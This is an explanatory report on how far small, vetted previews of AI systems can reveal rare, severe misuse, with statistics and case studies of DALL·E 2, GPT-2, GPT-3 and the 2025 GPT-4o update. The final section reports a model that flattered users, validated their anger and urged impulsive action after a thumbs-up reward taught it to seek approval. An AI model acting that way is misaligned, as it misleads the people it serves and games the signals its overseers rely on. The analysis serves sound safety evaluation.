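# What small AI previews can and cannot reveal about rare, severe misuse

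## What a small preview is, and what zero incidents in it can show

A small preview is the release of an AI system to a limited group before the developer opens it to everyone. The group might be a few dozen organisations under contract, a few thousand people from a waiting list, or tens of thousands of contractors whose identities the developer has checked. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies govern their internal systems, notes that companies often use some form of staged release before giving all outside users access.

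A developer may run a preview to find failures, which requires seeing each one only once. It may want to estimate how often a given failure happens, which requires a count, a denominator and a group that resembles the eventual public. Or it may mainly want to limit exposure, so that few people can do harm with the system while defenders prepare. Project Glasswing worked this way. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, describes how Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) gave selected partners early access to an unreleased model so that they could look for security holes. These purposes conflict because vetting users makes a preview safer but also removes the people whose behaviour the developer would have to watch to learn about misuse.

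Misuse here means deliberately using the system to do harm. This report covers rare, severe kinds, such as getting help to make a weapon or tailoring fraud to a particular victim. The base rate of a kind of misuse is the share of users who engage in it. An incident is one case of misuse, and a clean preview is one in which the developer recorded no incidents.

### The argument and the opposing claim

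The argument against relying on a clean preview is that previews are small and their users are selected. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may answer safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Similarly, a rate of severe misuse far too low to show up among a few thousand people can still mean hundreds or thousands of misusers once the model is released to a very large public. Selection makes misuse even less likely to appear in the preview, because developers admit people they can identify, often through an employer that could lose its contract, and someone planning a crime has good reason not to apply. If both points hold, the developer would very probably see a clean preview whether or not the system is dangerous in public hands, so a clean preview should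 not change anyone's estimate of that danger.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the best recent statement of the opposing claim. OpenAI argues that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, so a developer should pair its tests with limited, monitored deployment and keep the ability to pause or roll back. It had allowed limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks, and observed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model, and added monitoring that follows a whole task rather than single steps. It then restored limited access.

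The strongest case for a small preview is that most problems with a new system are not rare, so a few thousand people will run into them within days, at little cost and with little harm. The developer also gets records of real use, which it can use to tune a classifier (a separate model that reads prompts or outputs and flags or blocks harmful ones) and to train the staff who will review its alarms after full release. On this view, no sensible person offers a preview with no incidents as proof that no one will ever misuse the system, and criticizing the preview for failing to prove that misses its purpose.

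OpenAI's episode is good evidence for that claim, but only for failures that start with the model. The people using the model presumably meant no harm, so any of them could have noticed the problem, and it hardly mattered that they were the company's own staff. Misuse starts with the user, so it matters a great deal how many users there are and who they are, and a formula can account for both.

### The chance of seeing at least one incident

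Let $p$ be the base rate and $n$ the number of preview users. Suppose for now that the users are a random draw from the eventual public, that they act independently of one another, and that the developer notices every incident. A given user does not commit the misuse with probability $1-p$. The chance that none of the $n$ users commits it is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one incident is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

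The second column below shows the formula's result for a preview of 3,000 users. The third uses the same formula to find the smallest preview with a 95% chance of at least one incident. The last is the base rate times 100 million, a plausible number of users for a popular system.

| Base rate of misuse | Chance of at least one incident among 3,000 users | Users needed for a 95% chance | Misusers expected among 100 million users |
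|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 100% | 299 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 29,956 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 299,572 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 2,995,731 | 100 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the first four sample sizes for test prompts, and the same arithmetic applies to people. The top two rows support the case for previews, since a preview with 3,000 users will almost certainly reveal something that one user in a hundred does. Between the second row and the fourth, the chance of seeing at least one case falls from 95% to 3%, but the expected number of misusers in the public is still 1,000 in the fourth row. At one in a million, the preview would need about three million people, which for most products would amount to a general release.

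The same formula also gives an upper limit on the rate after a clean preview. Ask which value of $p$ would leave only a 5% chance of seeing nothing, and set $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, if no events occur in $n$ independent trials, the rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the limit is about $4.6/n$. The standard reference is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", which they wrote for clinicians who had seen no complications and wanted to know what that showed. The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 patients, it gives an upper limit of 15%, while the exact figure is 14%, according to Eypasch,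 Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

Those surgeons had a complaint much like the one against previews, that colleagues were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths and recommending the technique on that basis. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major blood vessel injury. The rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 0.4% in the largest series and 12% in the smallest.

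A preview of 3,000 users with no incidents puts an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate of misuse. In a public of 100 million, that would allow up to about 100,000 misusers. This is the highest number reasonably consistent with the data, not a forecast, and a smaller preview would give a higher limit even if the system were no more dangerous. The same confusion has come up in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor medicines, warns that the rule behind this limit can make side effects that nobody saw in trials look more frequent than they are.

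So far $p$ has stood for a kind of misuse that the developer had thought of in advance. Previews also turn up failures that nobody had listed, and the mathematics for these is more favorable to previews. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, ask how likely it is that the next output will contain a kind of failure not yet seen. Statisticians call this the missing-mass problem and usually illustrate it with a naturalist wondering whether the next animal will belong to a new species. The classic Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure each occurred once in 3,000 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session brings a new kind is 12/3,000, or 0.4%.

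Li and colleagues add a limit that stays valid however often the developer looks at it. With an ordinary confidence limit, a developer who checks every evening and stops testing the first time it looks good may simply have stopped on a lucky run. They also prove that the probability of an unseen kind of failure never rises as testing goes on and, under mild conditions, eventually falls to zero. This is a strong formal defence of previews, but it doesn't account for severity. If a developer stops once the chance of a new kind of failure is below 1 in 1,000 per session, the first million public sessions may contain up to about 1,000 such failures on average, and these could include the worst kind.

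### Who gets in, and who is watching

The table is based on the assumptions that preview users are a random sample of the public and that the developer detects all misuse. Neither holds in a real preview, so two more quantities are needed to account for the differences. The selection ratio $r$ is the base rate of misuse among preview users divided by the base rate among the eventual public. If vetted users are a tenth as likely as the public to misuse the system, $r = 0.1$. The sensitivity $s$ is the share of real misuse that the developer's monitor or reviewers flag.

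A preview user then commits the misuse with probability $pr$, and the developer notices with probability $s$. One user therefore produces a recorded incident with probability $prs$, and the chance of recording at least one is

$$1-(1-prs)^n.$$

The upper limit after a clean preview becomes $3/(nrs)$. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they try to show that a population is free of a disease using a test that misses some cases. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* multiplies the prevalence by the sensitivity of the test, then adds a term for healthy individuals who test positive. The formula here leaves out that second term, which amounts to assuming that reviewers can recognise and discard every false alarm. This assumption gets harder to defend as misuse gets rarer.

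The table below keeps the preview at 3,000 users and the public base rate at 1 in 1,000, the row that looked comfortable before.

| Selection ratio $r$ | Sensitivity $s$ | Chance of recording an incident | Users needed for a 95% chance | Upper limit on the public rate after a clean preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 78% | about 6,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 14% | about 60,000 | 1 in 50 |
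| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.5% | about 600,000 | 1 in 5 |
| 0 | any | 0% | no number suffices | none |

In the last row the formula reduces to $1-1^n$, which is zero for every $n$. If the vetting keeps out everyone who would misuse the system, a preview of a million people reveals no more about misuse than a preview of ten. Even when $r$ is above zero, a preview may need to be very large to detect misuse. For a misuse with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a selection ratio of 0.01 and a monitor that catches half of it, the developer would need about 60 million preview users for a 95% chance of recording at least one incident.

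Kaur proves the general point for benchmarks, the fixed sets of test prompts that developers run on a model, and the proof also applies to previews. Suppose all the harm comes from behaviour that almost never occurs in the test but is common in public use. The test will then find no harm, whatever the public rate is. Without some assumption that links the tested group to the public, finding no harm in the first puts no limit on the rate in the second. This is a stronger argument against previews than their small size, because a bigger preview at least helps with size.

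To correct for selection after the fact, the developer would need to know $r$, which nobody knows before release. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests that come from a different distribution than real use, but only for differences the tester knows. The ratio $r$ compares two rates, and Kaur notes that base rates for the gravest categories, such as chemical and biological weapons, are contested and largely unmeasured. Sensitivity is easier to estimate, because a developer can plant known examples of misuse in the preview traffic and count how many its reviewers catch.

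Selection can also make a preview group riskier than the public. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes risk-based sampling, in which vets account for the higher risk in some groups of animals when deciding how many to test from each. The closest equivalent in AI is red-teaming, where people or programs deliberately try to make a system do harm in order to find its weaknesses. If a preview group had $r = 100$, its 3,000 users would be equivalent to 300,000 ordinary ones. But hired attackers attack because they are paid to. Filling a preview with them reveals a lot about how the system responds to attack, but nothing about how many members of the public will attack it.

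### Messages are not people, and weeks are not months

Developers often count messages instead of users, which makes the results look far better. Suppose 3,000 preview users send 100 messages each and no message is harmful. Applied to 300,000 messages, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the rate of harmful messages, but the limit on the share of users who send them is still 1 in 1,000. The two limits differ because messages from one person are not independent trials. Whether somebody means harm depends mostly on the person, so after 99 harmless messages from an accountant, the hundredth adds no information about other users.

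Statisticians handle this with the design effect. If each of a number of clusters contributes $m$ observations, and $\rho$ measures how alike observations within a cluster are (0 for not at all, 1 for identical), then

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho,$$

and the effective sample size is the raw count divided by it. With 100 messages per user and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is 20.8, so the 300,000 messages are worth about 14,400 independent ones. With $\rho = 1$ they are worth exactly 3,000. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into the zero-incident formula is only a first approximation. The direction is certain, though: clustering always makes a clean result more likely at a given rate.

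Users also cluster. Stevenson's example is a survey of donated cooking stoves with 75 households per village and $\rho = 0.20$, which gives a design effect of 15.8. By the same calculation, 3,000 preview users from 40 organisations of 75 people would count as about 190 independent users. This uses the stove survey's $\rho$, and the right value for misuse could be much lower or higher. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found that none reported the dependence between observations, which a reader would need to make this adjustment.

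One of those disclosures reported harm per prompt but not per response. In the document that accompanied its Claude 2 model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, and Kaur could not recover it.

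Time is a separate problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for people who pool medical studies, lists two things to check in any report of zero events: how thorough the detection was, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. A preview usually lasts weeks. A fraudster may need months to learn what the system does well, build tools around it and gain a particular victim's trust. Someone working towards a weapon may spend just as long on questions that any student might ask. If misusers take six months on average to reach the harmful stage, and reach it at a steady rate, about a fifth of them will reach it during a six-week preview. If none can reach it in under three months, the preview will catch nobody, and $s$ is zero however good the reviewers are. Adding users does not help. Jones and colleagues concede a related limit, that data from a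 beta test can partly correct for the difference between test queries and real ones, but not for changes over time.

### Arrival and compliance

The base rate $p$ has so far covered everything between a person's intention and a harmful result, but for many purposes it is better to split it in two. The arrival rate, $a$, is how often a user turns up who is malicious, can use the help, and asks for it. The compliance rate, $c$, is how often the model gives such a user what they asked for. If an incident means that someone received harmful help, then $p = a \times c$.

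People who argue about previews often confuse the two rates, but a preview with no incidents can result from very different situations. Suppose $a$ is 1 in 100,000 and $c$ is 1. Almost nobody asks, and the model helps everyone who does. Now suppose $a$ is 1 in 100 and $c$ is 1 in 1,000. Many more people ask, and the safeguards stop nearly all of them. In both cases $p$ is 1 in 100,000, and a preview of 3,000 users has a 97% chance of ending without an incident. In the first case the system has no working safeguard. In the second, the developer should find about 30 malicious users in its records, all or nearly all of them refused. The developer can tell the two cases apart only if it logs refused requests as well as successful misuse.

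The two rates also call for different methods. A developer does not have to wait for a criminal in order to measure compliance, because it can put the harmful requests to the model itself. Jones and colleagues do this with what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt, sampled once, produces a specified harmful output. It is often small without being zero. If prompts $1$ to $k$ have elicitation probabilities $e_1$ to $e_k$, the chance that at least one of them yields the harmful output is

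$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-e_i),$$

which is the preview formula again with prompts in place of people. A prompt that works one time in 1,000 will almost certainly fail for someone who tries it once. Someone who tries it 500 times succeeds with probability 39%, and 3,000 tries bring that to 95%. Compliance thus depends on persistence, and preview users who bump into a refusal and move on reveal little about what a determined person would get.

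Arrival is much harder to measure in advance. Jones and colleagues set it aside by assuming that queries in the test and queries after release come from the same distribution, which lets them isolate the effect of scale. Arrival can also change. It presumably rises when a system becomes known for being able to help, or when a way around its safeguards starts to circulate, and both are more likely after a public release than during a preview.

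### Updating on a clean preview

The rule of three answers the question of which rates are compatible with the data. A developer about to release a system wants to know something else, namely how far a clean preview should shift its belief that the system is dangerous. That takes Bayes' rule, and a simple case is enough to see the size of the effect. Suppose there are only two possibilities, a misuse rate of zero and a rate of 1 in 100,000, and the developer considers them equally likely. Under the first, a preview of 3,000 users is certain to be clean. Under the second it is clean with probability $(1-0.00001)^{3000} \approx 0.970$. The probability of the dangerous rate after a clean preview is therefore

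$$\frac{0.5\times 0.970}{0.5\times 0.970+0.5\times 1}\approx 0.49.$$

With a dangerous rate of 1 in 100,000, random selection and perfect detection, the probability falls from 50% to about 49%. With $r = 0.1$ and $s = 0.5$, it stays within a tenth of a point of 50%. If the dangerous rate is instead 1 in 1,000, again with random selection and perfect detection, the same preview lowers the probability from 50% to under 5%. Both sides can cite these numbers, because the preview is strong evidence about misuse that one user in a thousand commits but next to no evidence about misuse that one in a hundred thousand commits.

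Kaur makes the same comparison between a given rate of harm and half that rate, using a test of 520 prompts. When the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. When it is 1 in 100,000, a single harmful output carries about 266 times as much evidence as a clean result. The critics tend to have the rarer harm in mind, and the defenders the more common one. These figures also mean that a preview for rare misuse is worth running for the small chance that it catches something, since one confirmed incident would rule out a rate of zero.

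How much evidence a developer needs before release depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur suggests comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe system with the harm of an unnecessary delay. If a developer regards the unsafe release as 100 times worse, it should release only once the odds that the system is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. If it initially considers incident rates of zero and 1 in 100,000 users equally likely, reaching that threshold would take a preview of about 460,000 representative users with no incidents, assuming any incident would be detected.

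Even odds were only an illustration, and the choice of starting point matters more than usual when the count is zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) takes an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A dye that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new dye has one. The rule of three puts the upper limit for the new dye at 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's rate. Few radiologists would take 1.8% seriously, because of what they already know about dyes. When Winkler and colleagues start from a prior centred on the old rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%, the same 167 patients give an upper limit of 0.11%. They also show that supposedly neutral priors give very different results from one another in this situation.

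For an AI developer, the previous model is the equivalent of the old dye. If 100 million people used it for a year and the developer's monitoring worked, its record supports a much lower starting estimate of the misuse rate than any preview could, and a clean preview then lowers that estimate slightly. How well the record applies to the new model depends on how similar the two models are. If the old model couldn't help with a particular kind of misuse, its low rate of that misuse is poor evidence about the new model, and 3,000 preview users without an incident won't make up for that.

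## The DALL·E 2 preview of 2022

OpenAI had little such record to go on in April 2022, when it began previewing DALL·E 2, which turns written descriptions into images. The main fear was that people would use it to make fakes. Michigan Public (2022) reported that OpenAI had closely guarded the system because bad actors might use it to spread disinformation. The preview is the best early evidence that a small release catches common failures easily, although it helped OpenAI measure problems it already suspected more than it helped OpenAI discover new ones.

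### From 400 people to three million

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team the system. One of their main suggestions was to release it at first only to trusted users, and OpenAI agreed, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI gave about 400 people access: its employees and board members, plus hand-picked academics and creative professionals. They could use the images only non-commercially. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports 200 artists, researchers and trusted users at the start, which suggests that about half of the 400 were employees.

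Users had to accept a content policy, which OpenAI says ruled out violent, adult and political images, among others. Filters refused prompts and uploaded pictures that seemed to break the policy, and software and human reviewers monitored what users made. From mid-May OpenAI let in up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. In a July post, *DALL·E 2*, OpenAI reported that the preview included more than 3,000 artists in more than 118 countries. Six days later, it announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it was starting to invite a million people, and in September it dropped the waiting list. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

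| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Images made |
|---|---|---|
| April | about 400 employees and invited guests | not reported |
| 18 May | the first group, plus up to 1,000 new users a week | over 3 million in total |
| 20 July | the preview group, plus the first of 1 million invited people | not reported |
| September | anyone who signed up; over 1.5 million users | over 2 million a day |
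| 3 November | over 3 million users | over 4 million a day |

By November, users were making more images in a day than the roughly 3 million OpenAI had reported for the first six weeks.

### What the May figures imply

Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made over 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible policy violations. Human reviewers confirmed that about 30% of the flagged images were violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible.

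Multiplying the two rates gives confirmed violations in at most about 0.015% of downloaded or shared images, or 1 in 6,700. Jang doesn't say how many of the 3 million images users downloaded or shared, so the total number of violations is unknown. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway* instead described the 0.05% as a share of the images generated. If users downloaded or shared every image, there were up to 1,500 flags and 450 confirmed violations. If they downloaded or shared one in ten, there were up to 150 flags and 45 confirmed violations.

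The 30% is the monitor's precision, the share of flagged items that are real misuse. Reviewers therefore looked at about seven harmless images for every three violations, a manageable load. It also follows that the monitor wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 2,800 harmless images. OpenAI had to run the monitor on real use to learn either number, and both would help it decide how many reviewers to hire for a million users. Nobody outside the company knows the monitor's sensitivity, the share of all violations that it flagged, and OpenAI may not have known it either.

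Some of the roughly 400 early users, or of the few who joined before mid-May, broke the rules badly enough to lose their accounts. So even heavy vetting did not bring the selection ratio to zero for ordinary rule-breaking, though the ratio may still have been low. If preview users were a tenth as likely as the public to make a forbidden image, and the monitor caught half of those images, a recorded rate of 0.015% would correspond to a public rate of 0.3%, twenty times as high. Jang also doesn't break the violations down by type, so a nude and a faked atrocity would count the same.

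The three million images are also a much smaller sample than they appear. If the group still had about 400 users in mid-May, each had made 7,500 images on average. With the same within-cluster similarity of 0.2 as in the earlier examples, the 3 million images would provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. The sample can also be counted in users. If none of 400 representative users committed a certain kind of misuse, the rule of three means that up to 0.75% of the public might still commit it. That would be 22,500 of the 3 million people using DALL·E in November. The preview group was not representative, however, because it consisted largely of employees and their guests.

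### Harms that could not show up in the count

For deepfakes, the low rate in May is close to uninformative, because OpenAI had asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. Jang thought the request had helped limit harm, and it presumably had, but it also meant that the rate came from a preview in which the most worrying use was excluded. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reported that OpenAI relaxed the rule in June, a month after it had published the rates.

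Deception also depends on how someone uses a picture afterwards. The Decoder gives the example of a photorealistic image of fictional children in a war zone. A reviewer at OpenAI might see only a prompt and a sad picture, because someone adds the fraudulent caption later on another website. The reviewer could catch this only by guessing the user's intention.

The figures also exclude refused requests. The rate covers only images that passed the filter and that users then kept, so it cannot separate how often users attempted misuse from how often the system complied. A thousand blocked attempts to make propaganda would have left the 0.05% unchanged, and Jang gives no count of refusals.

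OpenAI asked users to report problem images, but these users needed the company's goodwill to keep their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models and their effects, suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing it if they share unflattering results. OpenAI chose its own testers, so some unflattering results may have gone unreported.

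Logs would also not show whether demonstrating the technology had led others to invest more in similar tools. OpenAI's own risk document, quoted by Vox, warned that this could happen even if the preview itself did no harm.

### What OpenAI found and fixed

Previews are especially good at exposing over-blocking, where a filter refuses harmless requests. In *Dall-E 2 false positives for content violations*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports being refused "Vestal virgins shopping for clocks at a flea market". Another thread, *Using "tug of war" in DALLE prompt*, began after a user received a warning over a children's game. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?*, explaining that it had built the filter to err on the side of caution. Suspensions were automatic, but staff reviewed them and restored access to anyone suspended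 unfairly.

Vetting users hardly matters when estimating a monitor's false-positive rate, the share of harmless use it flags, because well-behaved people are the right sample for this. They also complain when a filter gets in their way. By July OpenAI was reporting more accurate filters and crediting the preview, but it gave no before-and-after error rates.

Demographic bias is weaker evidence of the preview's value, because OpenAI knew about the bias before the preview started. Machine Learning Times' *DALL-E 2 Creates Incredible Images—and Biased Ones You Don't See* describes early tests, by red-teamers and by OpenAI, in which the system drew white men by default, sexualised women and reinforced racial stereotypes. OpenAI had also traced part of the cause to its removal of violent and sexual pictures from the training data, which made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and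 the word "man" only 6% less frequent. Giving more weight to some of the remaining pictures brought both changes to within about 1%. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes this work, which relied on counting words and did not require any users.

Vox doubted that learning about problems was a strong enough reason for even a limited launch, since OpenAI already knew about many of them. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, replied that much could not be predicted and that contact with reality was valuable. He also said that some researchers wanted to release the system because competitors were catching up. Vox had the stronger argument about whether a launch was needed to discover bias. Users did supply sensitive and biased images from real use, which helped OpenAI design and test a fix.

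That fix arrived in July. When a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter", DALL·E 2 now produced a more varied set of people. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Outside researchers soon noticed that the system seemed to be adding words to some prompts, as the title of New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) indicates. The improvement may have been limited. OpenAI had given "CEO" as an example of a prompt the fix covered, but Luccioni, Akiki, Mitchell and Jernite later found that DALL·E 2 produced white men 97% of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director", according to href.leiden.digital's *See how biased AI image models are*.

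OpenAI also began rejecting uploads that contained realistic faces, as well as attempts to depict public figures. It listed these changes among the lessons of the preview but did not report that any preview user had made a damaging fake. The company had feared such fakes before it admitted anyone, so the preview may have given it time to build these protections rather than the idea for them.

OpenAI documented its next preview better. In 2023 it gave an early version of DALL·E 3 to a small number of users and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that about 3,500 images, just under 2.6%, contained public figures, sometimes when the user had not named anyone. At that rate, a sample of about 115 independent images has a 95% chance of including at least one such failure. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer list of blocked names and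 a classifier that removes such images after the system makes them.

The same trial exposed a fault in OpenAI's monitoring. Its baseline classifier for sexual images scored 98.4 on a set from red-teaming but only 63.7 on a set from the trial, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A developer that had tested only on the red-team images would have missed this fault. Cleaner training data and other changes raised the score on the trial images to 85.1. This result supports using previews to set up later monitoring more strongly than anything OpenAI published about DALL·E 2. Even so, OpenAI had trouble finding natural examples of some unwanted content, such as sexual images that nobody had requested, so it had GPT-4, its text model, write artificial prompts to make up for the shortage.

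### Silence about GPT-2, surprises from GPT-3

OpenAI had used evidence from limited releases before, with its text generators. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Over the next nine months it published larger and larger versions for anyone to download, so it restricted the model's size, not who could use it. When OpenAI released the full version in November, it wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This finding mattered to the decision because OpenAI had warned in August, in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019), that malicious use of a smaller version could change its plan to release the full one.

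The lack of observed misuse was weak evidence of safety because OpenAI had little chance of seeing misuse. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so OpenAI had no record of what they asked for. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's longer report, explains that OpenAI monitored public discussion spaces for early signs of misuse. If ten groups had been misusing GPT-2, and each had a 2% chance of discussing it somewhere OpenAI would look, there would have been an 82% chance that OpenAI saw nothing. Someone who first gave these ten groups a 50% chance of existing should still give them a 45% chance after learning that OpenAI saw nothing.

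The record also did not cover the most important version, because OpenAI published the full model only on the day it made the statement. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had already shown that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies after some extra training, so the open question was whether anyone would use it that way. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such systems grew more reliable and coherent, so a year of little observed misuse of GPT-2 is limited evidence about its successors.

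OpenAI concluded only that threats from less skilled actors were less immediate than it had thought, and acknowledged that sophisticated criminals or states could be operating undetected. Monitoring forums is a sensible way to learn about people who discuss their misuse there, but it can miss those who keep quiet. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), written when Anthropic had returned to restricted access, notes that the harms feared from GPT-2 never materialised and suggests that this was partly because alternatives had become available.

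OpenAI could monitor how people used GPT-3 because it offered the model through an interface on its own servers, starting with a private beta in June 2020. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which OpenAI published a month before the DALL·E 2 preview, reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malicious software. The misuses it had not anticipated, or had not expected to be so common, included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

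These findings are more useful than the absence of misuse reports for GPT-2, because even one confirmed spammer shows that the rate of misuse is above zero and lets a developer start building a detector immediately. OpenAI changed what its detection systems looked for, and it built new classifiers and tests after finding that existing academic datasets often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing.

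Limited deployment also helped OpenAI test one of its safeguards, a cap on the length of GPT-3's outputs. The company had set the cap because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then let a small number of customers generate longer outputs in a pilot and found that the cap had little effect on policy violations. It came to suspect that short posts, which can amplify misleading content, might be the greater risk. A small group was enough because OpenAI was comparing common violations under two settings instead of waiting for a rare one.

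It is harder to judge how much a small preview alone would have revealed, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the hundreds of actors turned up during the private beta and how many in the larger group that followed. Its list also can't show how common influence operations were, since the people who run them have more reason to hide, and are often better at hiding, than someone selling dubious medicines.

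## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had hand-picked the first testers of DALL·E 2, so that preview could not show whether a trial on ordinary users would do better. In April 2025 the company ran such a trial on an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The results looked good, and OpenAI released the update to everyone. Within days it was obvious that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. The trial had missed a very common failure, the kind that defenders of previews say small trials catch easily.

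### Release and withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

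*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### Four checks before launch

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, including an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups. The A/B test is the closest thing in the episode to a small preview.

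| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (stored test sets) | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and were likelier to return daily |
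| Expert testers | How the model came across in long hands-on use | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks included a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

According to OpenAI, the expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the problem before launch, and its post-mortem understates how specific the warning was.

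Both accounts agree on why OpenAI went ahead. It had favourable numbers from tests and users but unfavourable impressions from a few expert testers, and it went with the numbers. That rule was defensible, since experienced testers will find something to dislike in most updates. But nobody had measured what these testers objected to, so the numbers were not evidence against their objection. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to block releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B results look good.

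### Why more users would not have helped

Under the detection formula, $1-(1-prs)^n$, this trial had about zero chance of recording the problem for any $n$, because no metric recorded flattery and the sensitivity $s$ was therefore about zero. The other terms should have been favorable. The failure was common, so $p$ was high, and OpenAI presumably drew the test group from its ordinary users, so the selection ratio $r$ was close to 1.

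A larger trial would have made matters worse, because users liked the flattery. Suppose that people prefer the flattering version in 52% of side-by-side comparisons. After 1,000 independent comparisons, the result is only about 1.3 standard errors above an even split, and a cautious analyst would call it a tie. After 100,000, it is more than 12 standard errors above, and the same analyst would confidently recommend the flattering version.

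The training made this outcome more likely. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which taught the model to produce answers people rated well. According to the company's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then judged the result partly by thumbs-up ratings, on which a model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well.

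Experiments support the idea that people fail to penalise flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who chatted live with a sycophantic model had 8% more trust in its performance and 9% more moral trust in it than people who chatted with a non-sycophantic one.

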